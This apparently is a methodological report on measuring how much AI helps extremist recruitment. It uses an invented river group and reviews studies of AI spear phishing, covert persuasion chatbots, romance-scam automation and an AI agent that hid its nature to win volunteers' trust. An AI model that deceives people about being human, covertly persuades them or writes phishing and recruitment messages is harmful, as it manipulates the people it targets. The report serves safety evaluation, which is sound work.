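They break the chance of success into steps, and estimate each step's probability on the condition that the attacker has completed the previous one:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". In the river group, this condition brings selection into the calculation. The evaluator needs the probability that someone continues given that they answered an AI-written message, and that probability may differ for people who answered an organiser's message.

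Murray and colleagues report volume uplift, the increase in attempts across all attackers, separately from efficacy uplift, the increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds. In recruitment, volume corresponds to the number of first contacts, and efficacy to the product of the conversion rates. None of the four factors dominated across the nine models, and attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change. The reasons given include a greater risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure, which limit capacity rather than skill.

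One of the modelling difficulties Murray and colleagues faced would also arise in recruitment, because the quality of an early step may only become visible later. In some of their models, reconnaissance cannot fail, because an attack without it would never start. They therefore include its quality in the success rates of later steps. In recruitment, a message that honestly describes river work as cold and muddy may bring fewer replies but more members, because the people who come know what to expect. The gain would appear in the joining rate, although the opening message caused it.

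The second difficulty is that some attackers perform only part of an attack. Some criminals break into accounts and sell the passwords, and most of the damage comes later, when a buyer uses them. Murray and colleagues had to make rough assumptions about how often that happens, and suggest linking separate models in future. An evaluator who tests only AI-written first contact must make a similar assumption about the human stages that follow.

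### How uncertainty accumulates

Suppose an evaluator thinks that each of the river group's four conversion rates could plausibly be half or twice the best guess. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel out. When each rate is uncertain by a factor f in either direction, the factor F for the result is approximately:

(ln F)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)²

If every f is 2, F is 4, so the estimate of 2 recruits has a range of 0.5 to 8. If all four guesses err in the same direction, perhaps because the evaluator is generally too pessimistic about recruitment, F is 16 and the range is 0.125 to 32.

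Even a perfect measurement of one stage leaves a wide range in the estimated number of recruits. If a large test establishes that the reply rate is 5%, and the other errors are independent, the range narrows only to between 0.6 and 6.6 recruits.

The ratio of recruits with AI to recruits without it can be much more certain than either number. If the system doubles replies and leaves every later rate unchanged, it doubles recruitment, whatever those rates are. This does not hold when limited capacity or selection changes the later rates. If the extra repliers could be anywhere from certain not to join to as likely to join as the others, the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 2 even with unlimited capacity, and more data on replies would not narrow that range.

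Murray and colleagues handle uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a plausible value for each factor, multiplies the values and records the spread of results. For a scenario involving a ransomware attack on a small company, nine cybersecurity experts each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Each draw uses one expert's values for all the factors, so if an expert gives consistently high estimates, these are multiplied together rather than mixed with other experts' lower ones.

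The spread of results grew in almost all the models as the assumed AI capability rose. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The four main factors contributed to the uncertainty about total risk to a similar degree, so knowing any one of them would not have removed most of it.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate the experts. In the one scenario where they could compare the two, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline ranges. Narrowing a range with a long upper tail lowers its average, which partly explains why estimated risk fell in two scenarios once attackers had AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their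 exact numbers for decisions.

The scenario closest to recruitment is phishing by amateurs, in which the attacker also writes to strangers and hopes for an answer. Of the nine scenarios, it had the largest estimated increase in risk from the AI systems available in 2025, and the simulated experts gave personalised emails as one reason. But the capability scores behind that estimate came from two benchmarks of hacking tasks, neither of which tests persuasion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a benchmark for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or information. This gap affects the final estimate, but readers see only a wide range and can't tell from it that nobody measured persuasion, the most important step.

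## Testing AI at a single stage

A test at a single stage can measure persuasion, which Murray and colleagues did not do, provided real people send the messages and real people decide whether to answer.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, make the general case for such tests. Developers mostly score AI models on fixed sets of questions, ask people to judge the answers, or try to provoke harmful ones. None of these methods measures uplift, which the paper calls "harmful capability uplift". It lists nine public evaluations that tried to measure it, all about weapons or hacking and none about recruitment. Four give no sample size, and the largest of the others had 100 participants.

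### The procedure

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what an AI system adds when the river group writes to residents. The test has five steps.

1. Choose one stage and write down the event that counts as passing it. Here it is a reply within two weeks that isn't a refusal.
2. Fix the baseline by deciding who the recruiters are, which tools they have, how long they may take and what they earn for success.
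3. Randomly assign residents to the arms of the test, keeping households together, and randomly assign the recruiters too.
4. Count replies per resident contacted, and log all human work, including time spent correcting the AI system's messages.
5. Check the quality of those who pass. Organisers who don't know which arm a reply came from hold the same short conversation with a random sample of repliers from each arm, and record how many name a day when they could come.

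Random assignment makes the residents in each arm comparable, but not the repliers, so for the last step the evaluator should calculate how many people named a day per resident contacted. Suppose 120 people reply in one arm and half of them name a day, while 150 reply in another and 40% name a day. The second arm has 30 more replies, but 60 people plan to come in each arm.

### Four arms

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three arms: people with search and other ordinary tools, AI alone, and people with AI. A fourth arm, in which people have only a way to send messages, shows how much the ordinary tools contribute. People with AI must also keep the ordinary tools, or the test will compare AI with those tools instead of measuring what AI adds to them. In this invented example, each arm writes to 2,000 residents.

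| Arm | Replies | Reply rate | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 100 | 5% | 67 |
| People with search and older tools | 120 | 6% | 40 |
| People with AI | 150 | 7.5% | 30 |
| AI alone | 120 | 6% | 2 |

Each comparison answers a different question:

- **What does AI add?** People with AI got 30 more replies than people with search and older tools. This is the stage uplift.
- **What did older tools already add?** They brought 20 more replies than people got alone. Without this arm, an evaluator might credit the AI system with gains that a mail-merge program could deliver.
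- **Do people still add anything?** People with AI got 30 more replies than AI alone, but spent 28 more hours. A group short of time might let the AI system write by itself.
- **Can AI replace people at this stage?** AI alone got as many replies as people with older tools and saved 38 hours.

Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio:

U = result of people with AI ÷ result of people without AI

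In the example, U is 150 ÷ 120, or 1.25. Using people alone as the baseline would raise it to 1.5. If the baseline is zero, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that AI has made something newly possible. In recruitment, a zero baseline may be due to chance. Recruiters with a true reply rate of 2% who send 100 messages have a 13% chance of getting no replies.

### How many people a test needs

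In a safety test, missing a real danger usually does more harm than raising a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend testing enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Many behavioural studies are designed for only an 80% chance.

The evaluator would need about 7,300 residents in each arm to detect a rise in the reply rate from 6% to 7.5% with that certainty, but only about 600 to detect a doubling to 12%. With 2,000 residents per arm, the 30 extra replies in the table could easily be due to chance. These figures also assume that all writers are equally good. The writers in ISD's trials differed greatly in skill, so the analysis has to allow for such differences.

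Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting. That threshold is too high for recruitment, because much smaller gains at several stages can multiply into a large overall gain.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that the AI system is harmless. The evaluator can support that claim with an equivalence test. Before the test starts, they decide how large an uplift would be negligible, say a ratio below 1.1. They may call the uplift negligible only if the whole range of plausible values falls below that limit. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to register their plans in advance, in an archive run by government AI safety institutes. Access would be restricted because the plans themselves could help someone cause harm.

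### Getting a reply

The closest trials of AI-written messages to strangers used phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or revealing a password. An early one, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), found that AI-written and human-written emails did about equally well at a large educational organisation. Newer trials personalise each email.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, came close to a four-arm design with 101 participants. Generic emails drew clicks from 12% of recipients, emails by human experts from 54%, emails by AI alone from 54%, and emails by AI with human help from 56%. AI alone drew 4.5 times as many clicks as the generic emails, but no more than the experts. If the groups were about equal, each had about 25 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly 20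 percentage points on the 54% figure for AI alone. The trial was therefore too small to show whether AI matched the experts or did considerably worse. It also used AI models from 2024.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university. Emails personalised by an AI system had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 24.2% for 100 emails that an experienced researcher personalised by hand. Generic emails had a click rate of about 4%, whoever wrote them.

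Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but the groups they compared were different kinds of people. The AI system could personalise emails only for employees with public information online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have such information, and about 7% clicked on the AI-written version and 5% on the human-written one. The gain from personalisation was therefore closer to 1.5 or 2 times, but this is a rough estimate because the numbers are small.

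AI's advantage over the researcher was in labour. The researcher needed seven minutes per email, while the AI system took about 45 seconds of computing time and cost about three US cents. To match the system's 330 clicks, the researcher would have had to spend about 159 hours writing some 1,360 emails. The AI system wrote much worse emails than the researcher but could still produce far more clicks. The cost estimate leaves out the time people spent reading every email before the system sent it. They removed four, and a clandestine group that feared exposure might want the same check.

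These trials suggest that AI can make personal approaches to strangers very cheap. They are much weaker evidence of whether AI can get people to join an extremist group. A click takes a second, and a phishing email works because the recipient is mistaken about who sent it. A recruiter eventually has to reveal what the group is, and many people who clicked would presumably leave at that point.

### Building trust

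Romance-baiting scams proceed in stages, much like recruitment. Workers contact strangers, befriend them over weeks and then pass them to senior staff, who push a fraudulent investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficked into the work. In one division of about 300 people, 87% handled first contact and trust-building. Insiders considered the final stage too important to automate.

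A scam group could therefore automate most of its labour and still rely on a few skilled people at the end. The baseline for measuring uplift can also change quickly. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, so a test of a new AI system in this setting should compare workers who use it with workers who already use an older one.

Gressel and colleagues then asked volunteers to text with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed that both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) installed it for the AI agent and four (18%) for the human. They also gave the AI agent higher trust scores.

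The two partners recommended different apps, so the choice of app could explain some of the gap. The human partners had only six hours of training and took part as one of their normal work duties. Volunteers sent the AI agent 70% to 80% of their messages, which may have been because they enjoyed talking to it more or because it was more available. If it was more available, a full-time human recruiter could remove that advantage, so the evaluator needs to know how many hours the human partners spent.

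The study shows that an AI agent can win some people's trust over a week, but it can't provide a conversion rate for regular conversation. Participants were told to write every day, so everyone who finished would have passed that stage. Another ten volunteers withdrew, citing lack of time or interest, and a recruiter would have lost them. The study also stopped before any meeting. A recruit who comes to a meeting because of a friendship with an AI agent won't find that friend there, so the group would need a person who could take over the relationship.

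### Changing an opinion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in experiments involving 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text, and then rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

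AI's lead seems to come from the quantity of text it produces. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't paste in prepared answers as a recruiter could. AI's lead might be smaller against people who can do this.

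*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares AI with an older tool, standard campaign advertisements. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, the AI models were more persuasive.

People in such experiments have agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested an AI system that had to wait for the topic to come up. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use over eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of these people had one openly persuasive conversation afterwards.

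Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts correspond to changes in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 of about 1 percentage point for the covert argument, which could be due to chance, and 21 points for the open conversation.

One reason is that 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never encountered its argument, even after the researchers added features to steer conversations towards economics. This explains only part of the difference, because Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 on people who encountered the argument because of the experiment, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversations.

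Recruitment falls between these conditions. A recruiter can raise the subject openly but can't make a stranger stay and listen. If one in twenty people contacted agreed to a full conversation, and it changed their opinions by 21 points, the average change across everyone contacted would be about one point. Evaluators should therefore report how many people start a conversation as well as how much it changes their opinions.

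None of these experiments tried to persuade anyone to support violence. Even if AI proved equally effective at that, most people who agree with a cause do nothing for it, as was true of the Dutch peace movement.

### Getting someone to act

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave each of 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children, after a text conversation with AI, a professional fundraiser or a neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

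AI's threefold advantage mostly reflects larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the fundraisers. Joining a group, like giving, is a yes-or-no decision, so the 6-point difference is the more relevant figure. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of the earlier conversation, whether with AI or with a fundraiser.

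In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) invited 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments, a short conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. These figures measure the AI's effect but not its uplift, because no human persuader tried the same task.

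The versions of AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The two effects had a correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a true correlation of about 0.5 is still possible. But if the effects are unrelated, an evaluator can't use a test of opinion to predict action. This would also complicate Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal to estimate the uplift of new models from cheaper benchmark scores, because the benchmark would have to predict behaviour.

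AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and increased petition signing mainly among those who already did. An extremist group might therefore gain more by using AI on its sympathisers than by trying to convert opponents. This inference is tentative, because joining an extremist group is a much bigger step than signing a lawful petition, which takes a minute, or donating money one has just received. People who try to join can lose their job, family or freedom, and the group may still refuse them.

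### Lawful causes and consent

No evaluator can ethically recruit people into an extremist group to test whether AI helps. Researchers can use a charity, a petition or a volunteer group instead, but they must still decide how much to tell participants.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a study in which participants rated how suspicious sample emails seemed, because sending personalised phishing emails to their intended targets would raise substantial ethical concerns. However, someone who calls an email convincing in a survey might ignore it in their inbox.

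Other researchers withheld information and disclosed it afterwards. Heiding and colleagues told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and later revealed that the emails were phishing. An ethics board allowed Gressel and colleagues to conceal the AI agent. They screened volunteers for distress, monitored the chats and, after the debriefing, offered to delete volunteers' data. They recorded no harm, but one volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." A longer test of friendship would need stronger protection for volunteers.

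Czybik and colleagues did not ask for individual consent, because their trial was part of compulsory security training that an elected staff council had approved. That justification would not apply to a recruitment test among the public.

A study using the river group could involve much less deception. Adults could agree to receive messages from several local groups over the next few months, knowing that AI may have written some of them and that researchers will explain the details later. In the debriefing, researchers should tell people how they contacted them, let them withdraw their data and make it easy for anyone who joined the group to leave. However, people who expect a test may respond differently. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who received no warning clicked on more phishing emails.

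A lawful cause also lacks the stigma, secrecy and legal danger of extremism, so its conversion rates will probably be higher than those of extremist recruitment. The uplift ratio might carry over better, but it could still be too high or too low. If AI persuades by supplying many facts, it may help less when the recipient's main worry is whether to trust the sender. The test might also underestimate uplift, because extremists can lie and threaten, which an ethical test can't allow.

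Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring how similar a safe task is to the dangerous one, then using the score to estimate the probability that the safe task is a valid substitute. In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives a probability of 88%. The numbers are only illustrative, and the same formula would give 68% for a task with no similarity, so evaluators can't yet rely on it. A more modest check is to repeat the test with several lawful causes, from popular to widely disliked, and see whether the uplift changes, though extending the trend to an extremist group would still be a guess.

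Evaluators also need to decide what to publish. Gressel and colleagues withheld the code for their AI tools, as did Czybik and colleagues. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their donation and opinion transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with their results could help someone train a more persuasive model. A recruitment evaluation can publish its design, conversion rates and hours of labour without publishing the messages.

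### How a stage test can mislead

The choice of human comparison can double the apparent advantage of AI. In the opinion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points but coached debaters by only 4.1. The human comparison can also be too strong. Few groups have a recruiter as skilled as the phishing researcher in the German trial, so a group without one could gain more from AI than that trial suggests. Evaluators should pay the human recruiters for performance, give them time to prepare, and report results for more than one level of skill.

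Some outcomes change easily and then revert. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A stage outcome should require some time or effort from the participant, and the evaluator should check later whether the change lasted. For the river group, choosing a day to attend is a better outcome than saying that clean rivers matter, and attending is better still.

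An early test can overstate how useful an AI system will be, because its messages may work less well once people have seen many like them. Two phishing exercises at the German university in 2024 drew clicks from 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients, and a similar email in the later trial drew clicks from 4.1%. Employees may have learned to recognise such emails, though Czybik and colleagues note that holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the drop. Recruiters, however, may get better at using AI with practice, which would increase uplift. An evaluator can repeat the test after several months with recruiters who have used the system throughout.

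Participants may also differ from the people an extremist group would recruit. Volunteers in a paid study have already agreed to give it their attention, and few if any would consider joining such a group. Evaluators can first record how strongly each person supports the cause and then report supporters' results separately. Supporters are still an imperfect substitute for potential recruits, because someone who supports river clean-ups risks nothing by answering a message.

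## Testing from first contact to joining, and combining the two

A stage test stops before the group has met or vetted most of the people it reached. An end-to-end test follows everyone from first contact and counts the people who join. People carry out the human stages during the test, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess how those stages will go.

### What an end-to-end test captures

If the river group used an AI system for a whole season, its count of new members would already reflect how many conversations the organisers had time for and whether the extra people who replied were less interested. It would also reflect interactions between stages that nobody had thought to measure. For example, residents used to the AI system's quick, fluent answers might lose interest when an organiser takes over and needs three days to reply.

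However, the test can misjudge the effect of limited capacity if the same organisers handle both arms. Suppose they write to 5,000 residents in each arm and have time for 100 conversations. In the baseline arm 50 people are willing to continue, and in the AI arm 100 are. If the organisers choose among these 150 people at random, they talk to about 33 from the baseline arm and 67 from the AI arm. AI seems to double recruitment, but the organisers would have held 100 conversations without it too, since 100 of the 10,000 residents would have been willing at the baseline rate. An evaluator can instead randomly assign whole groups to work with or without AI. This takes many groups, because any single group may have better organisers.

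### How a final count can hide a gain

Some end-to-end tests require an AI system to do everything by itself. Suppose the system's messages double the number of replies the river group gets, but the system can't host a clean-up. Nobody meets the group, so nobody joins, and the system scores zero. Yet a group whose members host the clean-ups themselves could use the same messages to double its recruits.

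A test of partial automation should therefore let people do the stages that a real group would not automate. It is still an end-to-end test as long as it counts how many people join.

Another problem is that joining can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the AI system. The evaluator must also track participants throughout, and people who disappear from the records may differ from those who stay. The most serious obstacle is that so few people join.

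### How many people each test needs

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the share who pass without AI, and p₂ is the share who pass with it. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, which checks whether AI hinders recruitment as well as whether it helps. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%.

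To detect a rise in replies from 5% to 10%, the evaluator needs:

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430 people per arm

To detect a rise in joining from 2 to 4 per 10,000, the evaluator needs:

7.84 × (0.00019996 + 0.00039984) ÷ 0.00000004 ≈ 118,000 people per arm

Both tests need a similar number of successes. The first needs roughly 22 replies without AI and 43 with it, and the second needs roughly 24 new members without AI and 47 with it. The second test needs about 270 times as many people because joining is much rarer than replying. The table gives the same calculation for each outcome in the river group, assuming that AI doubles the success rate.

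| Outcome | Share of residents without AI | Share with AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 5% | 10% | 430 |
| Regular conversation | 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| Coming to a clean-up | 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| Joining | 0.02% | 0.04% | 118,000 |

The river group writes to 10,000 residents a season, so it would need almost 24 seasons to test joining. A much smaller test would be close to useless. With 10,000 residents in each arm, the group would expect 2 new members without AI and 4 with it, but about 27% of the time the AI arm would, by chance, gain only as many new members as the other arm or fewer.

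The 118,000 figure is a minimum. Using the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would raise it to about 195,000, and assigning whole groups instead of individuals would raise it further. Following people for just one stage beyond the reply would take a much smaller test, about five times the size of the reply test.

An evaluator can also start later in the recruitment process, with people who are already more likely to join. The best experiment of this kind studied ordinary hiring, and about one applicant in 18 started work.

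### AI interviewers in a hiring experiment

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, automated one stage of a recruitment process and followed applicants until a month after they started work. From March to June 2025, their partner firm, which hires customer service staff in the Philippines, randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent followed the same question guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

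The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that the firm assigned directly to a human or AI interviewer.

| Outcome, as a share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 1.12 |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 1.18 |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 1.17 |

The gain at the offer stage lasted through the later, human stages and grew slightly. In the revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

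An evaluator who looked only at the interviews might have predicted a worse result, because about 5% of applicants assigned to the AI ended the interview rather than talk to one, and the system failed in another 7% of interviews. When Jabarian and Henkel asked the firm's recruiters to forecast the results, 48% also expected lower retention after AI interviews, and only 13% expected it to be higher. Experts asked to estimate the later stages of extremist recruitment could misjudge them too.

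The recruiters also gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test when an AI had done the interview. A study that held the recruiters' behaviour fixed would have missed this change.

AI interviews sped up one stage of hiring but slowed the next. Among applicants who applied remotely and went on to start work, the median wait for an interview fell from 0.51 to 0.32 days. But the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.58 to 6.69 days, probably because recruiters had to review conversations they hadn't taken part in. The whole process took a median of 22 days with AI and 19 without, a difference that could be due to chance. A clandestine group with few trusted members might face a similar delay at vetting.

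The third arm shows why evaluators should randomly assign the use of AI. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI interviewer, and they scored lower on both parts of the test than those who chose a human. Comparing these groups would have made the AI look worse than it was.

The experiment can't show how many people the firm would have hired if it had used AI for every interview, because the same recruiters handled all three arms. Reviewing the AI's interviews may have left them less time for other applicants, or using the AI may have left them more. The firm also had a steady supply of vacancies, so recruiters could make an offer to anyone who was good enough, which a group with limited capacity couldn't do.

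These interviews differ greatly from extremist recruitment. The applicants had approached the firm and wanted a paid job, so they resemble people who contact a group themselves, not strangers who receive a message. The firm risked a bad hire, whereas a clandestine group risks admitting an informer. An interviewer mainly collects information, while a recruiter also has to win someone over. AI may be worse at that in some settings. Jabarian and Henkel cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which AI callers collected debts less effectively than people did.

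### A propaganda site that adopted AI

Evidence from hostile groups is rarer because researchers can't assign their tools. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used a change that one such operation made on its own. DC Weekly was a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, it copied articles from other sites almost word for word. It then began using an AI system to rewrite them with a political slant, which was revealed when some of its instructions to the system appeared in the published text.

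Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from the months before and after the change. The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times what it had been, and its articles covered a wider range of topics. To find out whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change. Articles from both periods persuaded readers, who found the site equally credible in either case. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance.

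The increase in output is hard to attribute to AI alone because, as Wack and colleagues acknowledge, other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time. Output had also dropped in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before the drop as their baseline, which makes the estimate more conservative. It is odd that rewriting articles would be faster than copying them, but the AI system also scored articles for importance, which Wack and colleagues think may have sped up choosing what to publish.

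The study has the advantage of observing real propagandists, whom no ethical experiment could recruit. But it measured nothing beyond what readers thought, and nobody knows whether more articles led more people to act. The 2.4 figure therefore describes one stage of the operation's work, not end-to-end uplift.

### What biology tests show about early and final outcomes

Researchers who study biological misuse have tested what people can work out on a computer and what they can do in a laboratory, and the results differ greatly.

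In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience difficult computer-based problems, some of which took hours. Those with AI answered over 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet. The paper describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.4. AI systems working alone often did better than the novices who used them, which is a good reason to include an AI-only arm.

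*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted a series of practical tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The two studies used different people and different tasks, so the first is not a safe basis for expecting a large effect in the laboratory. The second study, the laboratory trial, had too few successes for its final count to show whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

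The intermediate results were more informative. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate successes would be. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest loss and more than a doubling.

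Even intermediate results can mislead if researchers define a step too loosely. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with AI. The original coding counted 56 people with AI as having passed the step of choosing the right materials. Many had asked for several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the next stage was therefore about 41%, not 21%, and practical skill was less of a bottleneck than it had seemed. The river group would make the same mistake if it counted residents who ticked every date on a form as having arranged to come.

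Rodriguez, Mak and Admans also found that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The results of a careful eight-week trial can therefore be out of date by the time anyone has fully analysed them.

For recruitment, asking experts to rate an AI system's messages or plans is similar to the computer-based tests. It may show what the system knows, but not whether anyone would come to a meeting. Counting the people who join is like counting completed laboratory sequences, in that a small trial will probably find no effect even if AI helps. The most useful measurements are of the steps in between, provided each step has a strict definition.

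### Simulated recruits

An evaluator could avoid the sample size problem by having AI play the residents. A computer could quickly generate 118,000 of them for each arm, and nobody would receive an unwanted message. Researchers in other fields have already tried this widely. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) lists 53 papers that used language models to simulate specific sets of human data.

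It is much less clear that simulated people behave like real ones. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a critical review, finds that researchers validate this at best by arguing that a simulation resembles human behaviour, and at worst by asking a language model to judge whether its own output is believable. A convincing conversation is poor evidence, because a simulated resident can sound like a real one and still agree to things that a real one would refuse.

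*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilds published experiments, runs them with AI participants, and finds specific ways in which they fall short of human behaviour. More information about each person may not solve the problem. A recruitment test depends on people's decisions, and *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) argues that interviews give a model a person's traits but not the rules by which that person makes decisions.

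Unusual people are especially hard to simulate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a comparison of 3,200 people from 16 identity groups with language models told to play members of those groups. According to the title of that comparison, such models can "misportray and flatten" the groups, which means making their members too alike. Recruits are rare in almost any population, so a simulation that makes people too alike may leave out the people it is meant to study. Small errors matter too. If the simulation wrongly had one resident in 1,000 join, the river group would appear to gain ten extra members from 10,000 messages, five times the true number.

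The later stages pose another problem because they involve groups. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) notes that most validation of simulated users covers conversations between one user and one assistant. A newcomer at a clean-up meets several people at once and may decide to come back because of how those people treat each other.

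To validate simulated residents, an evaluator should have them predict the results of a real test before anyone has seen those results. The simulation must predict the difference between the arms as well as the general level. If it forecasts reply rates of 9% without AI and 10% with it, and the true rates are 5% and 10%, it has predicted an uplift of one percentage point when the true uplift is five. It should also predict how many people promise to come but don't, and its forecasts should stay much the same when the evaluator changes the underlying model or the wording of its instructions. It should also be more accurate than a simple guess, such as assuming that the gain in replies carries through to every later stage.

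A simulation that passed these checks for several lawful groups would still be unproven for extremist ones. ISD's counts of replies from real extremist sympathisers offer a partial check, but they don't cover meetings or anything after them. Language models trained to avoid harmful content may also portray these sympathisers inaccurately.

Simulated people have a more modest use in testing a study's materials. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a researcher describes the population for a planned study, and a language model generates 50 simulated participants. The researcher reads their reasoning to see whether they understood the questions as intended. The river group could check its forms and debriefing this way before involving real residents, without using any simulated conversion rates in its estimate.

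### A combined procedure

A test of a single stage leaves out too much, and a test of the whole process from first contact to joining needs too many people, so an evaluator can measure the early stages and model the rest. The river group can serve as an example.

The developer of the AI system first decides which result would change its plans. Suppose it will add safeguards if the system could raise a group's recruitment by half or more, which for the river group means 3 new members a season instead of 2. The developer must fix this threshold before the test, or it will be tempted to pick one that suits the result.

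The evaluator then tests the suspected bottleneck, which is probably getting a reply, because the river group writes to strangers. The evaluator randomly divides the season's 10,000 residents between two arms of the stage test, one with people using older tools and one with people who also have AI. The first arm gets 250 replies from 5,000 residents and the second gets 400 from the other 5,000, a ratio of 1.6.

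The evaluator then follows the repliers for one more stage, in which 50 of the 250 and 70 of the 400 go on to regular conversation. The ratio has fallen to 1.4, which suggests that some of the extra repliers were less interested. Trained helpers join the organisers for the test so that nobody who wants to talk is turned away. The figures therefore measure how many people are willing to continue, and the evaluator can account for the limit on the organisers' time later. With numbers this small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.0.

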